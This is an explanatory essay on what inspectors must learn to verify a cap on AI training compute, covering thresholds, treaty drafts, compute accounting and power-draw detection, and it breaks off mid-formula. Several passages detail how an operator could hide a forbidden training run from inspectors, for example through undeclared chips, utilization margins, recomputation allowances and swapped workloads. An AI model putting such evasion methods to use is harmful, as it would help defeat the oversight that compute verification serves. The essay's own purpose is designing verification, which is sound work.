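# The minimum set of facts a compute cap requires inspectors to learn

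## What a compute cap limits and what inspection puts at risk

A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on the computation that a developer may use to train an AI model, or that a facility may run, over a stated period. The idea goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrowed principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties to stop companies from building AI that outperforms human reasoning. Between parties who distrust each other, a cap is of little use unless inspectors can check it. These inspectors may work for a regulator, an international body or a rival state. They check the operator, which may be a data center's owner, an AI developer, or the state behind them. Inspectors have to learn something about what the operator's chips did, but a data center also holds a great deal of other information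 that the operator has good reason to keep from them.

### Operations, chip-hours and the cost of training

Engineers count computation in operations (or FLOP, for floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. Policy papers often take Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, as their yardstick. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations a second, or nearly 10^15.

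A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, whatever it computes. An H100 running at its peak speed would perform about 3.6 × 10^18 operations in that time, but real workloads fall well short because chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilization. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the utilization to get the number of operations performed.

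An AI model consists mostly of weights (also called parameters), numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is computation that changes those weights. A language model trains on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the chips run some text through the model to predict what comes next. They compare the prediction with the text that actually came next, which gives an error. In the backward pass, they calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed that error. A gradient update then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large runs as thousands or millions of these updates, on hundreds or thousands of linked chips, over weeks or months.

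A rough cost follows from the arithmetic. In the forward pass each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so two operations. The backward pass costs about twice that, since the chips must find out how the error depends on the weights and also how it depends on the intermediate values that pass between the model's layers. That makes six operations per weight per token for both passes together, and it is the figure in the European Commission's approximation for some language models of the ordinary dense kind, in which every weight works on every token:

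C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training computation, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One model on the Commission's list has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, so the formula gives roughly 3.3 trillion training tokens.

Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. It needs only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per weight per token. The same chips can do both training and inference, and a chip-hour of each counts the same.

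### Why computation is the thing to limit

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. They write that they would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation goes into training it. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while anyone who knows the plan for a training run can estimate the number of operations in advance. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models, so regulators can use that number as a rough guide to capability.

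The other reason is practical. AI chips are expensive and specialized, and the most advanced models need thousands of them. Shavit points out that the largest runs therefore leave a physical and logistical footprint, and that mostly large organizations can carry them out. Once a model's weights exist, however, anyone who holds them can copy them undetectably. A government that wants to act before then has few things it can control other than the chips.

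Training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year as methods improve. If that rate held, three years from now a developer just under a cap of 10^25 operations could match a model that takes 2.7 × 10^26 operations to train today. This is why the MIRI draft would restrict AI research as well as training, which is much more controversial, and why most serious proposals allow the cap to be revised. A limit on training also doesn't restrict models that already exist, so Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives an example with two limits, 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one.

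### Three thresholds and their legal effect

A compute threshold can mark where training becomes illegal or where a developer has to file paperwork. The thresholds in US Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) and the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 51*) are of the second kind. Of the three instruments below, only MIRI's draft agreement contains a cap.

| Instrument | Threshold | Effect above the threshold | Status |
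|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations to train a model (10^23 if mainly on biological sequence data) | Developer reports to the federal government | Rescinded January 20, 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Peak of 10^20 operations a second in one networked cluster | Owner reports the cluster's existence, location and computing power | Rescinded January 20, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 operations, cumulative, to train a model | Law presumes "high impact capabilities"; extra duties follow | In force |
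| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 operations for a training run; 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Prohibition | Proposal |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^22 operations for a training run | Advance report, approval and monitoring | Proposal |

Under the American order, a company above the reporting threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and how the model had performed in safety tests. It could train a model of any size if it reported this information. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump's administration rescinded the order on its first day. The administration's June 2026 order set up a voluntary way for the government to get early access to advanced models. Under the text in the Federal Register, that part of the order can't be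 read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

In the European Union, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "systemic risk" (roughly, to be one of the most capable models available), and its provider must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The provider must also meet other obligations, including tracking and reporting serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that fails in these duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Training above the threshold remains lawful, and the Commission can change the threshold as technology changes.

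MIRI's draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the compute used to train the models of their day. They estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four set prohibition thresholds, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The other four concentrate on verification and leave the number open.

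### What an inspection can expose

A compute cap limits a quantity, which an inspector could in principle learn without learning much else. Activity data are measurements of how chips were used, such as time, power, operations or the volume of traffic between them. Content is the code, the weights, the training data, and users' prompts and outputs. Much of the reason to inspect content comes from rules about a model's purpose. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so a rule that separates the two gives inspectors a reason to examine the code and data. A plain cap applies regardless of purpose, but inspectors still have to distinguish training from everything else a data center does.

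One facility may hold the secrets of many parties. Training data alone can include health records, banking data under secrecy laws, trade secrets and classified material. Scher and colleagues list all of these as things inspectors must not disclose. A data center that rents out its chips also holds the data of its customers, who have no part in any agreement and may include armed forces. The MIRI draft would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities, and some smaller owners would keep their chips at a shared site and use them remotely. This would make the chips easier to count, but it could also put more people's secrets in the same facility.

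Weights require particular caution because an inspector who copies them, unlike one who looks at a missile, leaves with the model itself and the benefit of whatever its developer spent on it. Shavit therefore makes confidentiality a design requirement. He looks for the smallest set of actions that a verifier can demand of a developer and still detect a violation with high probability, without a high risk of leaking weights, data or training settings.

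States have rejected arms control for reasons of this kind. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states make so few agreements, since a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. But inspection also reveals other information, which can give the monitoring state a military advantage. A workable deal needs monitoring that is likely enough to detect cheating without making that advantage too large.

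They set this out in a model with two states, one that may arm and one that monitors. Suppose first that the arming state admits no inspectors, so that its rival relies on spies and satellites. A deal can then hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right side represents the temptation to cheat. Secret arming costs k and succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it succeeds, the state can expect W from a conflict instead of the V it would get if the deal collapsed. The left side represents the penalty. S is the most that the deal can offer the state for complying, and the state loses it if its arming succeeds (which everyone then notices) or if the rival detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts payoffs that come a period later.

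The deal fails if τ is too low. In the model, letting inspectors in raises τ, but it can also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war and worsen the inspected state's. Past some point, the monitoring state does better by using what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman find that bargaining over the degree of openness does not always help, because under some conditions no degree both raises τ enough and leaves the monitoring state better off keeping the deal.

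Their historical cases fit the argument fairly well. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. On their reading, Iraq had nothing to hide, but its obstruction kept the inspections from reassuring the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on having inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the construction of capital ships, which each navy could verify through espionage. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements likewise covered arms that each side could watch from outside, and they accepted inspections in the rare cases where both sides judged the exposure to be mild.

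The trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets seems to apply almost directly to data centers when rival states inspect each other, especially where a facility does military work. It applies less well to a domestic regulator, because a company cannot withdraw from a law as a state can withdraw from a treaty, and because much of what the company stands to lose is commercial. The trade-off is severe when the same access that reveals cheating also reveals secrets. Designers of inspections can make it less severe by using an instrument that reports only chip use, which would improve detection while revealing much less.

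Demand for such instruments grew in 2026, when employees of AI companies called on governments in an open letter to "pace" frontier development (discussed in Fist, Khan and colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on engineers working on the technology. In November, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their computation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) worked out a version that logs all of it in chip-hours. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools were still not ready to deploy on December 1, and expected that a treaty signed then to pause training would probably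 mean shutting down data centers.

### The example: one facility under a cap of 10^25

The examples from here on use an invented facility with 100,000 AI chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100. Together they reach 10^20 operations a second, the level at which Executive Order 14110 required the owner of a cluster to report it. The operator has declared the site and had little choice. Scher and colleagues consider data centers above roughly this size hard to hide, because their buildings and power draw reveal them.

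A treaty might forbid any training run of more than 10^25 operations, as one of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* does. European rules use the same threshold but allow runs above it. Under the treaty, the operator would submit a declaration every 30 days stating which chips it has and what it used them for.

Over 30 days, the facility's 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. At peak speed, they could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, 26 times the cap of 10^25. If they all worked on one model, they would pass the cap in just under 28 hours at peak speed, or in a few days at realistic utilization. An inspector who knows only the number of chips cannot tell whether the operator broke the treaty several times between declarations or spent the whole month answering customers' questions with a model it finished a year ago.

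## How the wording of a cap determines which facts are needed

What the treaty forbids determines what else the inspector in this example has to learn. Shavit asked how little inspectors can demand of an operator and still detect a violation, if the operator will break the rule only when it can still appear compliant. Nobody can answer that question without knowing the rule. A limit on each training run and a limit on everything a building computes in a month could both be called compute caps, but inspectors would need different facts to check each one.

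### Five rules and what breaks them

Under the example treaty's limit on training runs, inspectors could ask for the number of operations in every run, but they may manage with less. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes ways for cloud companies to measure their customers' computation, points out that a customer's total is an upper bound on any single piece of work within it, even if nobody knows what the work was. So if the whole facility performed fewer than 10^25 operations, no training run there can have broken the treaty. That would mean using less than 4% of its peak capacity for the month, however, and a busy facility will use far more. The inspectors then have to split the total. Let R be the number of operations in the largest declared run, and U the number that the inspectors cannot account for. In the worst case all of U went into the largest run, so the operator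 has shown compliance if

R + U ≤ 10^25

Inspectors who can establish this do not need to know what the models are for or who the customers are. But they do have to carry both numbers over from one declaration to the next, since training can last for months. If U came to 6 × 10^24 operations every month, the operator could pass each month's check and still have had enough operations for a run of 1.2 × 10^25 after two months. Both numbers also have to include other sites if a run could have spread over several.

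A cap's definitions can add to the facts inspectors need. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a training run is any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including further training of a finished model. Because the limit is lower for models that existed before the agreement, inspectors also have to know whether a run started from the weights of one of those models. The draft counts either the total operations in the number format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Inspectors therefore need to know the format too, unless they assume the one that gives the highest count.

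A limit on a facility's total operations over a period requires fewer facts. It counts everything the chips compute, whatever the purpose, so inspectors need only an upper bound on the total. A limit on computing power, meaning operations per second, requires fewer still, because a list of chips is enough. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) distinguishes the computation a customer has done over a period, which matters for training thresholds, from the capacity available to it at a given moment, which matters for limits on what a cloud company may supply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "compute cap" for a ceiling on the computing power someone owns, and notes that inspectors can check it without asking about use. Rules that need so few facts tend to restrict all uses alike. A monthly limit of 10^25 operations would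 leave about 96% of the example facility's capacity idle, most of which might otherwise have gone to answering customers' questions.

Under a ban on training that allows inference, inspectors in principle need to learn only whether each chip-hour changed any weights. They need no quantities and no information about particular models. But a complete ban would require U to be zero, which no measurement can show, so in practice the ban needs a small allowance, which makes it a very low cap. (Scher and colleagues leave runs below 10^22 operations unmonitored, which is about a week's work for 16 H100s.) *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways an operator can show that it kept within the allowance. It can show that its chips are incapable of a large training run, or that enough of their time went to other work. If the chips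 are incapable, inspectors can mostly limit themselves to checking the hardware and its wiring.

A limit on model size forbids models with more than a certain number of parameters. Inspectors cannot determine a model's size from the number of operations used to train it, because that number also depends on the amount of data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (C ≈ 6 × P × D), so a developer could use 10^25 operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, or one with a trillion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. Inspectors therefore need an upper bound on the parameters of the largest model. They can ignore inference if the rule covers only training, but if it also covers running a model, they must inspect every chip that serves customers.

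A rule on training data or test results concerns the content of a computation. An operator might break such a rule by training a model on code for attacking computer systems, or by producing a model that scores above a threshold in a test of dangerous abilities. Inspectors may need only a yes or no about the data or the score, but they cannot get it from activity data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* observes that meters for power and network traffic cannot show anything internal to a computation. Confirming an answer can also take much more access than getting one. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) considers how outsiders could find out whether a model had seen a test's questions during training. They need only be able to ask whether a given item is in the training data, but someone must have the data itself to confirm that the replies are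 true. For a test score, inspectors must also be sure that they tested the same model that the operator trained or uses.

Rules of this kind are often attached to a plain cap. The MIRI draft requires developers to hand over information on all their training code and data for runs above 10^22 operations, and inspectors must verify that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. They have to examine the code because of that list. A treaty with only the 10^24 limit would not require this, although inspectors might still want the code to check the operation count.

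### The finding and the evidence behind it

Under all five rules, inspectors could report their finding in one word, but this doesn't determine how much the inspection exposes. "What inspectors learn" can mean the finding they report, the evidence that equipment processes, or the evidence that people see.

Suppose the finding is that a training run stayed under the limit. Baker and colleagues describe a trusted cluster, a small set of computers whose security both sides can confirm. Large amounts of information, including weights and code, may enter it, but only a small amount, such as a verdict on compliance, can leave. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing devices on the cables between a data center and the outside world to calculate a hash of all the data that passes. A hash is a short string that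 changes if the data change, but from which nobody can practically recover the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes. They can later pick some of them, and the operator must then send the underlying data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing them to the inspectors. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider hardware with built-in functions that could report the computation used in training or let outsiders test a model without direct access to its weights.

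People could reach the same finding by reading the material themselves. Under the MIRI draft, the international body's staff get supervised access to training data, with a log of who looked at what, and inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a similar arrangement where a representative of the inspecting side views data in a controlled room and takes away only what they can remember. This may be tolerable for training data, since nobody can memorize trillions of tokens, but it protects a clever training method much less well because an expert could remember the idea.

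Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data and learn only the result, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would hold up against every state. Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal more than it seems to if the inspectors choose the question. They learn little if they are told only whether a run exceeded 10^25 operations. But if they could ask about ten thresholds of their choice, halving the remaining range each time, they would know the size of the run to within about a thousandth of the original range. An agreement that promises only a yes or no therefore has to fix the question too.

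More seriously, a yes may cover only what the operator chose to show. Suppose a trusted cluster examines and approves every workload the example facility declares. If these workloads fill 95% of the chips' time, the other 5% leaves room for about 1.3 × 10^25 operations at peak speed, which is more than the cap. Or suppose the facility's own record is perfect but the operator has another 10,000 chips at an undeclared site. At peak speed, they would reach 10^25 operations in less than 12 days. Satellites also start to become unreliable at finding data centers at about 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU*.

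Shavit would prove that a forbidden run did not happen partly by proving which runs did. This works only if the proven runs and other uses fill the available time of all existing chips, and nobody has a complete list of those chips. *How to Catch a GPU* cites work by Epoch AI, a research organization, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them but identified the facilities of only 15%. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so governments with intelligence services could presumably do better. Still, finding no violations at declared sites is good evidence of compliance only if the search for undeclared sites was thorough.

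Every rule here thus needs a register of chips, which itself reveals information about a state's computing. In the MIRI draft, the register lists the location, type, number and connections of the chips in every cluster above the size limit, with serial numbers where available, and each state updates it at least every 90 days. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic information such as location or computing capacity could reveal strategic secrets. Baker and colleagues are less worried, pointing out that a rival cannot use a list of data centers the way it could use a stolen model, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

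### Four claims that inspectors have to verify

Baker and colleagues turn this into a general scheme. They start from declarations and ask how an operator could cheat. It could lie about its declared work, or describe it truthfully and hope that nobody notices a violation. It could also leave out some of the work that its declared chips did, or leave out the chips themselves. To exclude all of these, inspectors have to achieve four subgoals, each of which consists of verifying one claim:

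- 1.A: the operator really did the work that it declared.
- 1.B: the declared work complies with the rule.
- 2.A: the declared chips did no undeclared work on a large scale.
- 2.B: the operator has no undeclared large collection of chips.

"Large" here means thousands of advanced chips, or the work they can do over several months. If all four claims are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place. An operator who wants to cheat will look for the claim that inspectors check least well, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it with that check. If inspectors would detect false declarations 95% of the time but hidden chips only 30% of the time, the overall chance is about 30%. An operator might also combine a little undeclared work with a few undeclared chips, each too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin against this,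 such as setting the threshold for each check at half the size of the violation that inspectors want to exclude.

The scheme is meant for rules about models, data and code, including rules on deployment. The operator would declare its weights, its training and usage data and its training code, using technology meant to keep them confidential. An appendix explains what inspectors can leave out when a rule is narrower. A ceiling on chip ownership needs only 2.B. A rule that an operator must do something, such as run the model that its customers are paying for, needs only 1.A. If a rule forbids certain kinds of AI development, inspectors can establish how much computation went to development and how much to everything else, such as inference and scientific computing, and then check only the development.

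A limit on training runs belongs with this last group. Baker and colleagues don't discuss a facility limit or a limit on model size in the appendix, but their reasoning can extend to both. The table assumes a complete register of chips.

| Rule | What makes a violation | Smallest set of facts | Subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on operations in any one training run | One run passes the limit | An upper bound on the largest declared run plus all operations unaccounted for | 2.A and 2.B; 1.A and 1.B for training only |
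| Limit on a facility's total operations per period | All the work together passes the limit | An upper bound on total operations | 2.B; the quantity of work under 2.A, whatever its purpose |
| Ban on training, with inference allowed | Any training beyond a small allowance | An upper bound on the operations that could have been training | 2.A and 2.B, if inspectors can tell training from other work |
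| Limit on model size | A model has more parameters than the limit | An upper bound on the parameters of the largest model that the rule covers | All four; 1.A and 1.B for training only, if the rule leaves inference out |
| Rule on training data or test results | The data include forbidden material, or a score passes the threshold | A yes or no about the data or model that the operator really used | All four |

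1.B involves little more than comparing two numbers when the rule is a numerical limit, but for a rule on data or test results it takes most of the effort and is the part that requires a person or machine to handle the content.

### Why a rule has no single minimum

The table gives the facts needed to check each rule, but inspectors can learn them in different ways. Scher and Thiergart compare several for a limit on training runs. One is to rerun part of a declared workload in a trusted cluster and check whether it gives the declared result. The operator has to put its code at risk, even if inspectors see only whether the results match. Another is to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text for customers but not the stream of updates that groups would have to exchange to train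 a large model together. Inspectors can check this arrangement with cameras, network equipment and visits, without access to code.

Neither set of evidence contains the other, so neither is simply smaller. A company whose business depends on its training methods would probably prefer the cameras, whereas an armed force might rather let a sealed machine process its code than have foreign inspectors walk around the site. The slow connections could also prevent lawful work such as inference on video. At the extreme, the operator could switch off its chips, and inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips drew no power. Scher and Thiergart mention this as the trivial solution, suitable for emergencies. Shavit's question therefore also needs to specify how much permitted computing the parties want to preserve.

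The amount of evidence also depends on the error that they will tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues give the formula for random checks. If a share p of the operator's records is false, then k checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of the records are false, inspectors who check 3,200 of them have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If they needed to detect cheating only when 1% of the records were false, about 320 checks would give the same chance, and the operator would have to open only a tenth as many records. Shavit assumes the operator will cheat only if it expects to look innocent, so inspectors need only a chance of detection high enough to deter it. The chance needed will be lower for a company that fears prosecution than for a state that expects a military advantage.

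Inspectors must also decide whose information to trust. A domestic regulator might start with existing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network bandwidth use among the data that cloud companies already collect for commercial purposes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that these companies report each customer's total computation to the US government or an accredited auditor twice a year, supported by billing and utilization records. A rival state could hardly rely on company reports and records and would want its own measurements.

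Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, show how much inspectors might learn from one independent measurement, a facility's power draw, by looking for the rhythm of training in it. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had declared as inference but had not otherwise disguised, with a 1% false alarm rate. Against the best disguise they tested, it missed up to 73% of five-minute observations but still caught at least 87% of runs over a day. These are good results for a fact as innocuous as power draw, but the simulations compared training only with inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that power alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. If the example facility also rented chips to climate scientists, its inspectors might need further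 facts to enforce the same rule.

A brief look at content can sometimes reduce the information inspectors need afterwards. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could tolerate slowing its training by 20% to make it resemble inference. To counter this, they suggest that inspectors review the code once, while the chips are running an approved model, and record the power draw as a baseline. After that, inspectors would only check that the power draw stayed close to the baseline. Over a year this might expose less than repeated re-execution would, but the operator has to accept the most intrusive step at the start.

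The parties can also begin with few facts and let inspectors ask for more when something looks wrong. Baker and colleagues set out a sequence of steps for ambiguous findings: a request for clarification, a closer investigation of the site or activity, tests that release more information and, if necessary, people reading the operator's declarations and eventually its code. How often an honest operator has to go through these steps depends on the rate of false alarms. If each five-minute observation had a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, an innocent facility would produce about 86 in 30 days. Inspectors could raise the threshold for an alarm, but they would then miss more violations.

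## Chip-hours and total operations

For a limit on training runs, inspectors can start from the register of chips, which they need under every kind of cap. They multiply the number of chips (N), the length of the period (T) and the peak speed of each chip (F). The result is the largest number of operations that the chips can have performed:

C_max = N × T × F

If this upper bound lies below the cap, the inspectors need no other facts, not even whether anyone switched the chips on.

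### How far the upper bound goes

About 3,900 chips, each running at a full speed of 10^15 operations a second, would take 30 days to reach the example treaty's cap of 10^25 operations. An operator with fewer chips cannot have broken the cap within that month. But training can take longer, so inspectors have to choose a period as long as the longest run they want to exclude. Over a year, about 320 chips are enough to reach the cap. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations, both chip counts fall to a tenth.

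A chip's peak speed depends on the format in which it stores numbers, because it calculates faster with shorter, less precise formats. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the published speeds of the A100, an older AI chip, as 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit. If a treaty counts both kinds of operation alike, inspectors have to use the higher speed. If the chips in the example also worked twice as fast in a shorter format, about 1,900 of them could reach the cap in a month. Inspectors also may not want to rely on the manufacturer's stated speed, particularly if the manufacturer is from the same country as the operator. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known reference chips, or taking some apart and scanning them.

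At the example facility, the upper bound for 30 days is 2.6 × 10^26 operations, or 26 times the cap, so it can't show whether the operator complied. Inspectors have to establish that nearly all of the 72 million chip-hours went to something other than a forbidden run. A run of 10^25 operations at 40% utilization takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 9.6% of the month's total. If the operator spreads the run over six months, it needs only about 1,600 chips, or 1.6% of the chip-hours in that period. At peak speed, which inspectors would have to assume if they knew nothing about the operator's engineering, that share would be 0.6%. These percentages assume that undeclared work could use the whole cap. In practice the largest declared run uses part of it, so inspectors have to account for an even larger share of the chip-hours.

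### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means checking that the declared uses add up to all the computation that the known chips could have done. In Baker and colleagues' version, the operator lists its workloads and the number of operations in each. Inspectors confirm these numbers by calculating them from the models, data and code, or by rerunning parts of the work and counting the operations. Both methods require technology that keeps the content confidential. Inspectors separately measure the total computation the chips did, then subtract the declared work to find how much is unaccounted for.

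The subtraction is harder than it sounds because the two quantities are in different units. Workloads are measured in operations, but outsiders can most easily count chip-hours, and no fixed rate converts one into the other. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of workload, the hardware and the software quality. They propose three ways to deal with this.

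The simplest is to assume that the operator did its declared work efficiently. Inspectors count the hours during which chips were active, and then calculate how many of them the declared work explains:

Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

Suppose that the example facility's chips were active all month and that the operator declares 1.04 × 10^26 operations, or 40% of what the chips could have done at peak speed. If the inspectors assume 40% utilization, the account balances exactly. But an operator with better software may really have reached 45%. It would then have finished the declared work in 64 million chip-hours and had 8 million left, enough for a hidden run of 1.3 × 10^25 operations. More generally, such an operator can hide

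(true utilization − assumed utilization) × C_max

An error of 3.9 percentage points is therefore enough to hide a run of 10^25 operations if the run takes a month, and 0.64 points is enough if it takes six months.

Inspectors can guard against this by assuming a high utilization, but honest operators then fail the check. Baker and colleagues say that developers commonly reach about 50% in training. If inspectors assumed 50% for all work, an operator who truthfully declared work at 40% could explain only 58 million of its 72 million chip-hours. The unexplained 14 million would be enough for a run of 2.6 × 10^25 operations, so inspectors would have to treat a compliant facility as a possible violator.

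Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable utilization from data on similar workloads and clusters, or from theoretical models, and helping operators reach it. They acknowledge that this help would transfer technology to a rival, though the gains are limited and the recipient could pay for them. They also expect that significant errors may remain. Any estimate seems unlikely to be accurate enough for a facility as large as the example's. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. At 40% utilization, that is 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, about as much as the whole margin over six months. This daily variation averages out, but an improvement of the same size in the operator's software would persist.

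The advantage of this method is that it reveals little to inspectors. They learn when chips were active and how many operations each workload took, but not the pattern of activity within a workload.

### Recomputation and the choice of what to count

Another of the three methods estimates the operations the chips actually performed. Inspectors measure power, multiply the energy used by the chips' operations per joule, and compare the result with the declared operations. They no longer need to assume a utilization, but chips often perform the same operation twice, which creates a different problem.

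During training, the forward pass produces intermediate values that the backward pass needs later. Storing all of them takes a great deal of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chips compute them again. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer who declares a run of 10^25 operations although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration may be perfectly honest. It counts the operations that the model requires, as the formula 6 × P × D does, and leaves out the repetitions. (Repeating the whole forward pass once would add two operations per weight per token to the usual six, an increase of a third, so an increase of half is probably on the high side.)

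Whether a training run complies with a cap of 10^25 operations depends on which operations the treaty counts. Suppose a model requires 10^25 operations to train, but the chips perform 50% more because the developer repeats some of them to save memory. The run is exactly at the limit if the treaty counts only the required operations, and 50% over if it counts every operation the chips perform. Counting every operation makes measurement easier because inspectors don't have to separate repeated operations from new ones. However, it penalizes developers for saving memory, which doesn't affect how capable the model becomes.

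The accounts have to allow for recomputation under either definition. If inspectors accept 1.5 performed operations for each declared one, an operator that stores its intermediate values instead of recomputing them has room for hidden work. If the example facility declared several lawful training runs totaling 5 × 10^25 operations in a month, the allowance would cover another 2.5 × 10^25, or two and a half times the cap. If inspectors allow no recomputation, the honest developer in Scher and Thiergart's example cannot account for a third of the operations its chips performed.

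Baker and colleagues propose that the agreement set a maximum ratio and require operators to stay below it. At the extreme, the agreement could forbid recomputation, but this would make training considerably less efficient. The problem hardly arises in inference, where chips don't recompute anything by default. For training, inspectors can't simply combine the strictest assumptions from both methods. A developer may need recomputation to reach the high utilization that the first method assumes, so no real training run would satisfy both.

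An operator could also exploit differences between machines. Baker and colleagues imagine one server that could do 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B in a given period, and another that could do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares that it ran A on the first and B on the second, for 100 operations each. It actually ran B on the first and A on the second, for 200 operations each. It can therefore show results for the 200 operations it declared and has done another 200 in secret. Inspectors could prevent this by accepting only declarations that assign work to the machines best suited to it, but they would then need to know how well each type of machine handles each type of work.

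### Matching workloads to their physical signatures

In Baker and colleagues' remaining method, inspectors count active chip-hours instead of total operations. They accept the chip-hours in which power draw, data traffic or other measurements follow the pattern expected from a declared workload. They can learn that pattern by running the workload on similar hardware in a trusted cluster, or the operator may be able to calculate it.

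*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests an approach of this kind on five-second stretches of the current that feeds a chip. One of its detectors relies on recordings of individual workloads, made separately on the same chip with the same probe. Treaty inspectors would rarely have such recordings, since their reference chips would be in another building and might differ slightly from the operator's. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility that an operator could condense a workload into fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern, though they consider it an open question how well this would work.

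Matching can complement the assumption of efficient work, because a software change that raised utilization might also change the pattern. But matching exposes more information, since inspectors or their equipment have to handle a detailed record of each chip's activity, and the trusted cluster has to run the operator's code to produce something to compare it with.

Idle time affects all three methods. Chips that the operator has disconnected from power are easy to account for, but chips that are on and waiting for work are harder. A company that answers customers' questions may keep some chips in reserve for busy hours, and Baker and colleagues note that it may also sacrifice throughput so that users wait less. If 5% of the example facility's chip-hours went to waiting, that would be 3.6 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilization would be enough for half of a forbidden run.

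### What a power meter can establish about quantity

Every operation uses energy, so a facility's electricity consumption would seem to limit how much it can compute. Kimpson and his colleagues, who include Baker, tested how tight this limit is. They write the power that a chip draws as

P = r × F + P₀

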